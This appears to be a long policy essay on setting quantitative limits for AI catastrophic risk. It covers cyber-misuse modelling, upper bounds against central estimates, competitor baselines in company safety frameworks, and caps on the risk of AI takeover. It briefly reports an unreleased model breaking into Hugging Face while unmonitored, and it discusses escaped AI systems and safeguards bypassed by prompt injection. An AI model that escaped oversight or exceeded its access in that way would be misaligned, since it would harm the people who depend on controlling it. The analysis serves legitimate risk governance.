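Permanent loss of control is even harder to include in either kind of limit. If AI systems took power from humanity and killed nobody, the event would count as zero deaths and fall below California's threshold of 50 deaths or injuries. The 2023 survey of AI researchers covered such outcomes by combining extinction and "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" in one question. Regulators could likewise set one limit on the yearly probability of outcomes that humanity can't recover from and another on expected deaths from everything else. They would still have to agree on the probability, but not on how many deaths extinction is equivalent to.

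## Cyber risk models and the choice between central estimate and upper bound

Analysts usually estimate an AI risk as a wide range instead of a single figure. SaferAI, for example, has published detailed ranges for AI-assisted cyberattacks. Whether such a risk meets a limit can depend on which point in the range the limit refers to, such as the central estimate or the upper bound.

### How SaferAI breaks down an attack

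*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a leading state. For each kind, it multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success to get the expected damage per year in dollars.

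Their most fully documented example is ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment. In this example, groups of about ten experienced people break into companies with 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in a public web application. They also steal files and threaten to publish them. To estimate the chance of success, Murray and colleagues split the attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods, and leave out steps that can't really fail. The table gives their estimates for attackers who get no useful help from AI. The last row gives the product of each column.

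| Step | Low (5th percentile) | Most likely | High (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get into the network | 25% | 60% | 90% |
| Run their own code | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Gain administrator rights | 25% | 70% | 90% |
| Map the network | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| Spread to other machines | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Gather files | 75% | 90% | 95% |
| Keep control from outside | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Copy the files out | 70% | 85% | 90% |
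| Encrypt the files | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| All nine steps | 0.1% | 6.4% | 43% |

They assume ten such groups, each making 200 attempts a year, and damage of about $0.8 million per success, mostly recovery costs. With a 6.4% chance of success per attempt, the expected damage is $102 million a year. As a check, they estimated the attackers' earnings. If all of the roughly 3,000 people in this business earned as much per person, ransoms would total about $600 million a year, reasonably close to the $813 million that the analysis firm Chainalysis reported for 2024.

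The 43% in the last row is far more cautious than a 95% upper bound on the whole attack. If the uncertainties about the nine steps were independent, all nine steps would exceed their high values together in about one in 500 billion cases.

### How experts and benchmarks supply the inputs

To estimate what AI changes, SaferAI links each of the main factors to one of two benchmarks. Cybench consists of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench consists of real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. Experts then answer questions such as how likely attackers would be to complete a particular step if they had an AI that could solve every task up to a given difficulty. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they are that the true value lies in that range. They answer again after a group discussion. *A Methodology for Quantitative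 AI Risk Modeling* (2025) compares this reliance on expert judgement with practice in the nuclear industry.

Collecting estimates from experts is slow. The ransomware example required 50 estimates from each expert, and only nine of the 43 people SaferAI approached took part. For the other eight kinds of attack, SaferAI had Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulate five experts. The benchmarks also fit some factors poorly. SaferAI linked success in extorting a ransom to Cybench because its cryptography puzzles might indicate how well attackers can encrypt files, but skill at encryption is weak evidence of skill at negotiation.

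The experts differed in how well their ranges reflected their uncertainty. We might expect an expert whose best guess is far from everyone else's to give a wider range. Murray and colleagues measured how closely each expert followed this pattern, using a correlation in which 1 means the expert always did. The nine experts scored from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38. A "95% upper bound" built from such answers therefore reflects the experts' beliefs, and some experts' ranges are too narrow.

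A computer simulation combines the experts' answers. It picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, multiplies the values and records the result. Many such runs produce a distribution of yearly damage. Using one expert per run preserves the connections between that person's answers. The simulation is necessary because experts tend to report the mode, the most likely value, and Murray and colleagues point out that combining the modes of several factors and experts is statistically unsound.

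### What SaferAI found

For the ransomware example, the simulated experts' answers gave the following yearly damage, based on 100,000 draws.

| Ability of the attackers' AI | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best models in October 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| Solves even the hardest chosen benchmark tasks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

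The top of the range is about 200 times the bottom in the first row and about 100 times in the second. Both levels of AI would be within a limit of $500 million a year on this kind of attack if judged by the most likely figure, but both would exceed it if judged by the upper bound. Human experts estimated much larger increases from AI, in some cases more than ten times larger. Their distribution was also so lopsided that at least three-quarters of the simulated outcomes were below the mean.

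Murray and colleagues estimated that the best models of October 2025 raised expected damage in seven of the nine kinds of attack. The estimate fell for the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies, partly because the simulated experts predicted that AI tools might hinder attackers. They also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than SaferAI had used for a world without AI. This removed some of the very high values and lowered the mean, so part of the apparent fall in risk came from reduced uncertainty in the estimates.

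SaferAI advises against using its exact figures for decisions, and the ranges leave out important uncertainties. The estimates could be too high because they assume that attackers can get round a model's safeguards and that defenders don't improve theirs. They could be too low because they omit entirely new kinds of attack. The 95th percentile is an upper bound only if the structure of the model is right. AI models have also improved. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had already saturated a different set of cyber tests, run by the UK AI Security Institute.

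Jackson, Raman and colleagues say SaferAI's approach has become one of two main starting points for modelling AI risk. The other uses Bayesian networks, diagrams of how the probability of each event depends on others, to set risk thresholds. Their January 2026 report from the University of California, Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, applies such networks to cyber risk.

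*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a July 2026 report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), gives median estimates of the risk from malicious programs that spread by themselves and damage data. In 2025, GovAI asked experts and forecasters what would happen if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to develop elite tools for breaking into systems. In that scenario, the median estimate of the chance that a worm attack would cause at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Median expected damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year.

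That last figure is a median of means. Each respondent estimated average damage, and GovAI took the middle answer. If five people expected $1 billion, $2 billion, $5 billion, $20 billion and $500 billion, the median would be $5 billion and the mean about $106 billion. The median stops one careless answer from deciding the result. One of SaferAI's experts, for example, gave a figure a third of the value without AI, apparently having overlooked that value. But the median also gives no extra weight to a single expert who correctly sees a much larger risk.

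### How the summary figure decides the outcome

Suppose the limit on a model's chance of causing a catastrophe in a year is 1 in 10,000. Analysts estimate that chance with a lognormal distribution that has a median of 1 in 100,000 and a 95th percentile of 1 in 1,000.

| Summary figure | Value | Against the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Mode (peak of the curve) | 1 in 250 million | Passes |
| Median | 1 in 100,000 | Passes |
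| Mean | 1 in 2,000 | Fails |
| 95% upper bound | 1 in 1,000 | Fails |

On a logarithmic scale, the 95th percentile of a lognormal curve lies 1.645 standard deviations above the median. Here it is 100 times the median, so the standard deviation σ is ln(100)/1.645, or about 2.8. The mean is e^(σ²/2) times the median, or about 50 times. Capping the curve at 100%, since higher probabilities are impossible, only changes the mean to about 1 in 2,100.

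All four figures describe the same beliefs. The analysts think there is a 79% chance that the true risk is within the limit, so "probably complies" is an accurate summary. But about 88% of the mean risk comes from the 5% of cases in which the risk is above 1 in 1,000.

The median is hard to defend as a central estimate of catastrophic risk. If there were a 51% chance that a model was harmless and a 49% chance that it was certain to cause a disaster, the median risk would be zero, but the mean would be 49%, which is the chance of disaster given everything the analysts know.

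The upper bound isn't always more cautious than the mean. If there were a 96% chance that a model was harmless and a 4% chance that it was certain to cause a disaster, the 95% upper bound on the probability of disaster would be zero, while the mean would be 4%. An upper bound doesn't reflect how high the risk is beyond the chosen percentile, just as an exceedance limit doesn't reflect how large a disaster is once it passes the threshold.

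### Failure rates that developers can measure

Upper bounds make most sense when developers can run repeated tests. If a system fails each test with probability *p*, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/*n*. So 300 tests without a failure show only that the failure rate is below 1%. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests without a failure, or about 47,000 with one failure.

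The observed failure rate is misleading here because it is 0% after either three or 30,000 clean tests, while the upper bound after three is 63%. A developer that reports the upper bound has a reason to test more, since further clean tests would lower it.

The choice between central estimate and upper bound can also change the result when some tests fail. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives an example in which an organisation with a risk threshold of 0.25 considers a system acceptable because its estimated score is 0.18. If that score were a failure rate based on nine failures in 50 tests, the 95% upper bound would be about 0.29, and the system would not pass. With 90 failures in 500 tests, the bound would be about 0.21, and the system would pass.

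*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, April 2026) proposes certifying AI systems using an upper bound on their overall failure rate. A public authority first sets the acceptable failure rate and the range of inputs the system must handle. The developer then makes small random changes to inputs, measures how often the output goes wrong, and calculates the bound. The system gets a certificate only if the bound is no higher than the acceptable rate. An outside body can repeat the test without access to the model's internal workings. A material update to the system requires a new test.

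The size of the bound depends on the formula as well as the data. Levy and Perl use Hoeffding's inequality, which makes few assumptions and which they describe as "notoriously conservative". Using it to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence takes about 150 million tests without a failure, instead of 30,000. Their main example is an automatic braking system with a limit of one in a billion at 99% confidence, which would require about 2.3 quintillion test images even with perfect results. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the method may force developers to abandon models that are safe enough.

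The example also mixes units. The limit is one in a billion per hour of operation, but the tests measure the failure rate per altered image. A camera that takes 30 images a second takes 108,000 an hour. If every misread image caused a braking failure, a misreading rate of one in a billion per image would mean a braking failure rate of about 1 in 9,000 per hour. A real system would compare several images before acting, so the conversion would depend on how often errors persist from one image to the next.

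Independence is hard to achieve because many tests are variations of the same question. If a developer asks 30 questions in ten wordings each, and the model responds the same way to every wording of a question, the 300 tests provide only as much information as 30. The upper bound is then about 10% instead of 1%. If wording matters, the developer has to test the wordings that people will use. Levy and Perl cite evidence that small changes in syntax make leading language models switch between refusing and answering harmful requests 5% to 20% of the time.

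Representative tests are even harder to design when the danger is deliberate misuse. Attackers look for inputs that make the system fail, and random tests may miss those inputs if they are rare. A bound calculated from ordinary questions to xAI's filter would not have covered prompt injections, however many questions xAI had used. Levy and Perl exclude malicious attacks from their certificate and acknowledge that its statistical assumptions often fail for language models. The certificate therefore suits accidents, such as a misread road scene, better than attempts to get help with a weapon.

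### Adding up central estimates and upper bounds

A limit on a company's total risk requires adding up estimates for separate models or dangers. For example, a company might have ten models, each with a 10% chance of having a serious flaw. A model with a serious flaw has a 1 in 1,000 risk of causing a catastrophe each year, and a model without one has a 1 in 100,000 risk. The table compares the sum of the ten separate figures with the correct figure for all ten together.

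| Figure | One model | Sum of the ten | Correct total, unrelated flaws | Correct total, one shared flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 920 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Mean | 1 in 9,200 | 1 in 920 | 1 in 920 | 1 in 920 |
| 95% upper bound | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 330 | 1 in 100 |

Only the means add up correctly whether the ten models' flaws are unrelated or shared. If the flaws are unrelated, adding the upper bounds overstates the bound on the total by a factor of three, because all ten models are very unlikely to be flawed. Adding the medians understates the median of the total by a factor of 11. If all ten models depend on the same safety method, which is a realistic possibility for models from one company, they are flawed together or not at all, and the sum of the upper bounds is exactly right.

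This is the main practical argument for central estimates, and part of the reason the US nuclear regulator compares means with its safety goals. Means also make risks easier to compare, and they let whoever sets the limit decide openly how much caution to add. An upper bound already includes some caution, and the amount depends on each analyst's choice of percentile and methods.

Supporters of upper bounds reply that society shouldn't suffer for a developer's ignorance. A company that has barely studied its model can sincerely report a low central estimate, and a limit on the upper bound would make it gather evidence before release. This argument is strong against a limit on the median but weaker against one on the mean. If further study lowered the 95th percentile in the earlier example from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 without changing the median, the mean would fall from 1 in 2,000 to about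 1 in 38,000. So a limit on the mean also gives developers a reason to gather evidence, provided they honestly include the bad possibilities in their estimates.

Upper bounds can also be so high that no AI system could meet the limit. Righetti estimated a 1.0% yearly chance of an engineered epidemic with AI help, with a 90% range that reached about 13%. Applying a limit to the upper bound instead of the central estimate would make it about 13 times stricter for that risk. More evidence could lower the bound if the uncertainty were about a laboratory task, but it can do much less when the uncertainty is about how many people want to start an epidemic.

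### Safety margins and shaded estimates

A regulator can instead use a central estimate with a stated safety margin. With a limit of 1 in 10,000 and a tenfold margin, the mean estimate would have to be below 1 in 100,000. The amount of caution is then explicit, and the estimates can still be added together. The European code of practice also calls for a safety margin.

A fixed margin treats good and bad evidence alike. A model whose risk was shown by long experience to be 1 in 50,000, with almost no uncertainty, would fail, while a model with a mean of 1 in 120,000 based on a few experts' guesses would pass. The margin could grow with the uncertainty, but it would then be an upper bound in effect, and estimates would be just as hard to add.

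Companies have an incentive to underestimate risk under any of these rules, and the mean is easy to lower. In the example with a median of 1 in 100,000, moving the 95th percentile from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 3,000 lowers the mean from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 10,300. The model then meets the limit of 1 in 10,000, although the median is unchanged and few reviewers could say which 95th percentile was right. The upper bound would still be about three times the limit. A company could also lower its estimates by choosing which experts to ask or by simulating them. SaferAI's simulated experts gave much lower estimates of the increase from AI than its human experts did.

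A safety margin doesn't remove the incentive to underestimate risk, because a company that expects a tenfold margin can look for ways to make its estimate ten times lower. Making the estimates easier to check would help more. Murray and colleagues argue that publishing specific numbers lets experts see where they disagree. For example, a reviewer who thinks a 60% chance of getting into a network is too low can recalculate the total with a higher one. A regulator could also require companies to report both the mean and the 95th percentile, and to let someone else select the experts.

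Analysts can then combine measured rates and judged risks without adding a safety margin to each one. Suppose a safeguard passes 300 tests without a failure. If analysts began by treating every failure rate as equally likely, their mean estimate is now about 0.3%, a third of the 1% upper bound. A limit on the safeguard itself can reasonably use the 1%, because the developer can lower it by running more tests. An estimate of total yearly risk should use the full range around 0.3%, with any safety margin applied once, at the end.

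## Company safety frameworks and the choice of baseline

To work out how much its model adds to total yearly risk, a company has to subtract a baseline from the total. The baseline can be a world without AI models, the technology of a fixed year such as 2023, the company's previous model, or the models that competitors already offer.

### One risk against four baselines

Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophic biological attack depends on the best help attackers can get, and that it is 1% once a company releases its new model. The table gives invented figures for what the chance would be if attackers had only the help available in each baseline.

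| Baseline | Yearly risk in the baseline | Increase with the new model | New risk divided by baseline risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI models | 0.20% | 0.80 points | 5.0 |
| Best AI models of 2023 | 0.25% | 0.75 points | 4.0 |
| Company's previous model | 0.70% | 0.30 points | 1.4 |
| Competitors' current models | 0.95% | 0.05 points | 1.05 |

If the company's limit is an increase of 0.1 percentage points, it can release the model only by using its competitors as the baseline. The absolute risk after release is 1% in every row.

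In the GovAI policy brief *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025), Williams, Dreksler and colleagues point out that marginal risk is generally easier to measure than absolute risk, because a comparison can be informative even when both totals are uncertain. Risks that only AI can create are an exception. Nobody can lose control of an AI system in a world without AI, so the marginal risk against that baseline equals the absolute risk.

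Naming a baseline may not settle what it includes. Koessler and colleagues note that "current AI systems" could include the company's own earlier models or only its competitors'. A company could also count models it expects competitors to release soon. Each company might then behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

Companies should state the increase in percentage points, because analysts can convert points into harm. If an attack would kill a million people on average, 0.1 points means 1,000 extra expected deaths a year. Analysts can't do this with a ratio unless they know the baseline, as in the earlier comparison of heart attacks and shark attacks. For loss of control, the ratio is undefined because the no-AI baseline is zero. Increases in points can also be added together. The steps from each row of the table to the next, and then to the new model, are 0.05, 0.45, 0.25 and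 0.05 points, which add up to the full 0.80.

### Clauses on competitors' models

By October 2025, 13 organisations had published safety frameworks. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them compared their models with competitors', explicitly or implicitly.

| Company | When the comparison appeared | What the company wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023, broader from October 2024 | It might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones |
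| OpenAI | April 2025 | It could adjust its safeguards if another developer released a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | February 2025, partly removed in September 2025 | Whether it adopted its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones |
| Meta | February 2025 | A model is "critical" only if a threat scenario would not occur without it |
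| Microsoft | February 2025 | It considers what a model adds to existing tools, including open-weight models, which anyone can download |
| Amazon | February 2025 | It considers what a model adds to public research and existing tools, which may include other models |

Anthropic's 2023 safety framework allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. The 2024 version also covered a developer that was "on track to imminently pass" a threshold, so Anthropic could have loosened its restrictions because of a model that did not exist yet.

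OpenAI attached more conditions to lowering its safeguards. It would have to confirm rigorously that the other model had been released without comparable safeguards, and judge that lowering its own would not "meaningfully increase" the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change, share information to support it, and stay more protective than the other developer.

In September 2025, version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework dropped the sentence about adopting protocols. It still allowed lower security for a model that was not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security. Stelling and colleagues objected that the new version let the company justify a deployment by the deployment's marginal risk relative to competitors, and they lowered its score for defining a risk tolerance. Version 3.1, of April 2026, added "Tracked Capability Levels" in certain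 domains, according to an update to the announcement by Google DeepMind (2025).

Meta's test has a different weakness when two companies offer equally capable models. An attack that needs one of them would still be possible if either were removed, so neither model would be critical, even though removing both would prevent the attack. Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker who has breathed asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner can truthfully argue that its dust made no difference, but courts in some countries would still hold every owner liable. Meta's looser "substantially contribute" test avoids this problem.

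Some companies use one baseline to decide whether a model is dangerous and another to decide how well to protect it. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic in 2025 used a fixed 2023 baseline to judge how dangerous a model would be without safeguards, but took competitors into account when setting the safeguards. OpenAI has a similar combination, split between two documents. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document for complying with Californian and European law, compares a model's help with known biological and chemical weapons to that of the tools available in 2021. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains the clause on taking competitors into account. A model could therefore count as dangerous by the standards of 2021 and still lose some of its protection because a competitor's model is just as dangerous.

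OpenAI's clause may not last, because the company announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from 2023 (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI was still using the framework on 1 September, when it classified its Astra model, in *Path to Astra*, as the first to reach the critical threshold for cyberattacks.

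### Anthropic's version 3

Before 2026, Anthropic's clause was an exception to a general promise. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures that would keep risks "below acceptable levels". This set an absolute limit on risk from its own models, but not a numeric one.

Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, changed this. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since 8 July, separates what Anthropic will do whatever its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. For example, Anthropic will keep at least its present safeguards against ordinary users making known biological weapons. It recommends that every developer make a "strong argument" that its models do not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely, but it does not commit to meeting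 all the recommendations alone. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that some of these recommendations were unilateral commitments in the old policy.

Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. The overall risk depends on several developers, and if a careful one paused while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that the company could always revise the policy, and had always warned that it might if others did not make similar commitments. He accepts that readers could easily have taken the old policy as binding.

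The new policy does require more disclosure. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a report on the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards, and explains whether it thinks the benefits justify that risk. It promises to admit when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other companies' models. If the industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must also compare its safeguards with competitors', explain how the comparison affected its decision and report what it has done to encourage regulation. When marginal risk plays a major role, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the decision, as well as the chief executive.

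The policy also has commitments that depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has a clear lead with a model that can automate AI research, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead.
- If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, Anthropic will match or exceed them, and delay until it can.
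- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, though not necessarily delay.

The remaining case is a close race with at least one careless competitor. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause in this case but does not promise one. An absolute limit would also restrict the company most in this case, because its competitors would not wait.

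### The European code of practice

The European Union's code of practice sets out how companies can meet their legal duties for the most capable general-purpose models. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, based its template, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), mainly on the code.

For each kind of risk, a company sorts models into tiers by what they can do, including at least one tier that its models have not reached. The code doesn't prescribe the tiers or the safeguards for each. In METR's example for cyberattacks, a model reaches the tier if it can, half the time, solve hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. OpenAI's highest cyber tier has no such figure. A model reaches it if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help.

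METR's template bases the size of the code's safety margin on how uncertain the assessment is. As an example of its own margin, OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. In effect, it acts on an upper bound of the model's capability instead of a central estimate.

In METR's template, a company whose model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model doesn't have to give independent evaluators access to the new model or repeat the full assessment every six months. Under the code, a model can serve as the reference only if the company knows enough about its abilities and safeguards and has no good reason to think its risks unacceptable. The companies' own clauses instead apply when another developer's model is dangerous.

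The code does take competitors into account in its rules on theft. A company needs strong security only for models at least as capable as the open-weight models on the market, because a thief gains little by stealing a model when better ones are free to download. Williams and colleagues find it less clear whether a company could use the same reasoning to weaken its safeguards against misuse or accidents.

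### Why a company might lower its safeguards

The companies argue that extra protection achieves little if an equally capable, less protected model is available. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of success using one company's unprotected model and a 2% chance using another's protected one. If both are easy to get, the attacker will choose the unprotected one, and the second company's safeguards will prevent no attacks.

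The safeguards still cost money. OpenAI's new monitoring of its most capable training runs increases the computing needed by about 20%, according to Constantin. If the extra protection stops nobody, the company could instead spend that computing on safety research or a better product. Google DeepMind has made the related point that the social value of some safeguards is much lower if only one company adopts them.

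Similar reasoning sometimes appears in biosecurity, where one more laboratory working with a widely studied virus may add little risk. But those laboratories have strict outside supervision. Williams and colleagues doubt that an aircraft manufacturer could persuade a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people. European transport regulators also compare new systems with existing ones, but a French principle known as GAMAB requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the best of them, so a careless competitor doesn't lower the standard.

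### Testing the argument

To use the argument, a company must show that the other model is as capable as its own, that the other model has weaker protection, and that lowering the company's own safeguards would not raise the total risk. If the company is 80% sure of each and its errors are independent, it has about a 51% chance of being right about all three.

Judging another company's model is hard because companies struggle to judge even their own. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stronger safeguards without being sure the model had crossed the threshold that required them. In 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said monitoring had not been running because the company had underestimated what the model could do. A company may have only a competitor's published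 test results to go on, and these may be exaggerated or not comparable with its own. If it overestimates the competitor's model, it has a false reason to lower its safeguards.

Protections are even harder to see from outside. Companies apply some before a model's release, such as filtering dangerous material out of its training data, and keep others secret. How strong the protections appear also depends on the test. As described earlier, Grok 4.6 answered none of xAI's own dangerous questions but 41% of LatchBio's disguised tasks. A competitor looking for a reason to relax its own protections could cite the 41% without running the same test on its own model.

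Showing that total risk does not rise is the hardest part. Anthropic's old clause referred to a "small" increase and OpenAI's to one that is not "meaningful", but neither gave a number. For deliberate misuse, Williams and colleagues identify three conditions: attackers must know about the less protected model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together.

Suppose ten people attempt an attack, and only four of them know about the unprotected model and can run it. Those four each have a 10% chance of success. The other six use a well-known protected chatbot and each have a 2% chance, so the expected number of successful attacks is 0.52. If the chatbot's owner removes its safeguards, all ten have a 10% chance and the expected number rises to 1. Removing the safeguards therefore nearly doubles the expected number of successful attacks, even if the owner is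 right about the other model's capability and protections.

Accidents fail this test even if everyone knows about the other model. Suppose one company has 100 million users and weak safeguards, and its chatbot seriously harms two in every million users a year, for example by giving bad medical advice or encouraging suicide. A second company has 300 million users and better safeguards, and its chatbot seriously harms one in every two million users a year.

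| | Harmed by the first company's model | Harmed by the second company's model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second company keeps its safeguards | 200 | 150 | 350 |
| Second company lowers them to match | 200 | 600 | 800 |

The first company's model already exists in both rows, but it does not harm people who never use it. An attacker looks for the least protected model, so one such model may be enough. Ordinary users don't look for dangerous advice, and most of the second company's users would have avoided it. The risk from ordinary use grows with the number of people exposed, so the total rises whenever a popular model becomes less safe.

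Loss of control has the same problem, because each poorly controlled system can fail on its own. If one system has a 1% chance of escaping and another company adds an equally risky one, the chance that at least one escapes nearly doubles. Escaped systems might also make each other more dangerous by exchanging code and strategies. *Marginal risk is BS*, a forum post that rejects the whole approach, compares AI developers to a careless virus laboratory with a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. Over a year, that chance is 11% for one such laboratory and 21% for two. The comparison is strong for accidents and loss of control but weaker for misuse, where an attacker who already has one good source of help may gain little from another.

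Even accurate assessments could set off a race to the bottom. If one company blocks 40% of dangerous requests and two others block 95%, those two could cite the first company's weaker safeguards as a reason to weaken their own. OpenAI's condition that it must stay more protective than the other developer would still let it drop from 95% to just over 40%.

### When the baseline moves

Competitors' current models are also a moving baseline, because each new release raises the level of risk with which the next one is compared. Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, separate "pre-AI" baselines, such as the technology of 2023, from "post-AI" baselines, which include the most dangerous models already available. They reviewed companies' policies and found that developers did not consistently specify which kind they used. They warn that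 under post-AI baselines, each model may look safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. Ziosi and colleagues describe the same danger as a "boiling frog" dynamic.

Suppose the risk is 1% a year, as in the four-baseline example, and companies then make ten more releases, each raising the risk by 10% over the one before. The 2023 baseline is still 0.25%.

| Release | Yearly risk | Rise over the previous release | Same rise in points | Points above 2023 |
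|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.10% | 10% | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| Fifth | 1.61% | 10% | 0.15 | 1.36 |
| Tenth | 2.59% | 10% | 0.24 | 2.34 |

A limit of 10% over the best existing model would allow ten successive releases that each raise the risk by 10%, although the risk would then be 2.6 times as high. At 20 releases a year, this would take six months. The tenth release would also add more than twice as many percentage points of risk as the first, which is another reason to avoid ratios.

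A limit of 0.1 percentage points per release is better because it allows the first release but not the second, which would add 0.11 points. This slows the rise in risk but sets no maximum on the total. Companies could still bring the risk to 2% with ten releases that each added 0.1 points.

Rules that do not look like marginal risk limits can have the same effect. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes the most intensive checks for open-weight models that exceed the best closed models, and lighter checks for those well below them. If closed models improve, an open-weight model that could help with a biological weapon might need an outside audit this year and only a simplified evaluation two years later, without having become any safer.

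### Remedies

One remedy is to keep the baseline fixed at 2023. Each release in the example would then be measured by the full increase since that year, so a limit of one percentage point would stop the third, at 1.33%. But the measurement gets harder as the baseline gets older. To estimate what attackers could do with the tools of 2023, researchers need volunteers who work without newer AI, and may also have to bar the volunteers from search engines that now write answers with AI.

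Companies also need to specify which technology their baseline freezes. If cheaper laboratory equipment raises the risk without AI by 0.5 points, a company that froze only AI is allowed a total risk 0.5 points higher than before. For a company that froze all technology, the same increase uses up half of the one-point limit, even though AI didn't cause it. The Frontier Model Forum raises this problem and warns that a fixed standard could handicap careful companies if others ignored it.

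A frozen baseline doesn't show what a single company contributed either. In the four-baseline example, risk with the new model is 0.75 points above its 2023 level, but withholding the model would reduce risk by only 0.05 points if competitors' models stayed available. Every company with a similar model would report about 0.75 points for the same increase, so regulators who added these figures together would count it more than once.

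Companies can instead report both the increase in risk since a fixed year, which shows how far the risk has risen, and the increase over what is already available, which shows how much one release adds. Anthropic's promise to admit high absolute risk partly does this, and Alaga and Chen recommend that all developers make clear which baseline they use. Reporting both figures would take little extra work once a company had made the estimates, and would make it harder to choose the more flattering one, but it would not stop the company from releasing the model.

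Of the three, only an absolute ceiling stops the rise regardless of the baseline. With a ceiling of 1.5% a year, the fourth release in the example could go ahead at 1.46%, but the fifth could not, even if it added only a little more than 0.04 percentage points. Alaga and Chen's advice to prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable also implies a ceiling, because somebody has to decide what level is unacceptable.

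A ceiling on absolute risk is hard to apply because nobody can measure that risk well, and a company can't enforce the ceiling on its competitors. If one company reaches the 1.5% ceiling first, the next has to hold back a model that may be safer than the one already on sale. A regulator could make the first company reduce its risk to make room, but a company could only withdraw its own models. A ceiling therefore needs a regulator with authority over all the companies, which could use increases since a fixed year as evidence of how close the total was to the ceiling. Until such a regulator exists, companies can at least state both increases in percentage points and name the year they count from.

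## A cap on each company's risk and the total across companies

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project outlined a cap of this kind for the leading American companies, which the federal government would enforce. Outside assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and every company would have to keep that chance below the cap, for example 1% a month. In the group's example of a transition to AI that outperforms top human experts, the cap would cut the chance of AI takeover from 75% to around 40%.

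The 1% covers one company for one month, while the 40% covers all the companies for the whole transition. Whether the two figures agree depends on how many companies there are and how long the transition lasts.

### What 1% a month adds up to

The formula for using one allowance many times also works across companies. If *N* companies each have an independent risk *p*, the total risk is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, or about *Np* when *p* is small. Three companies at 1% a month each have a combined monthly risk of 2.97%, very close to the 3% from simple addition. Over 18 months, they use the monthly allowance 54 times, and the formula gives a total risk of 42%, while addition would give 54%.

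The table shows the total if every company uses its full 1% every month.

| Companies | 12 months | 18 months | 30 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 17% | 26% |
| 3 | 30% | 42% | 60% |
| 6 | 52% | 66% | 84% |

The AI Futures Project assumed three companies and worked back from the 40% to an average of roughly 1% a month per company. That average adds up to 40% if the transition lasts about 17 months, which is close to the 18 months the example gives for full speed. But a cap is supposed to slow companies down. The group estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development halted, so a capped transition might last 30 months. The total would then be 60%. To keep it at 40%, the three companies would have to average 0.57% a month each.

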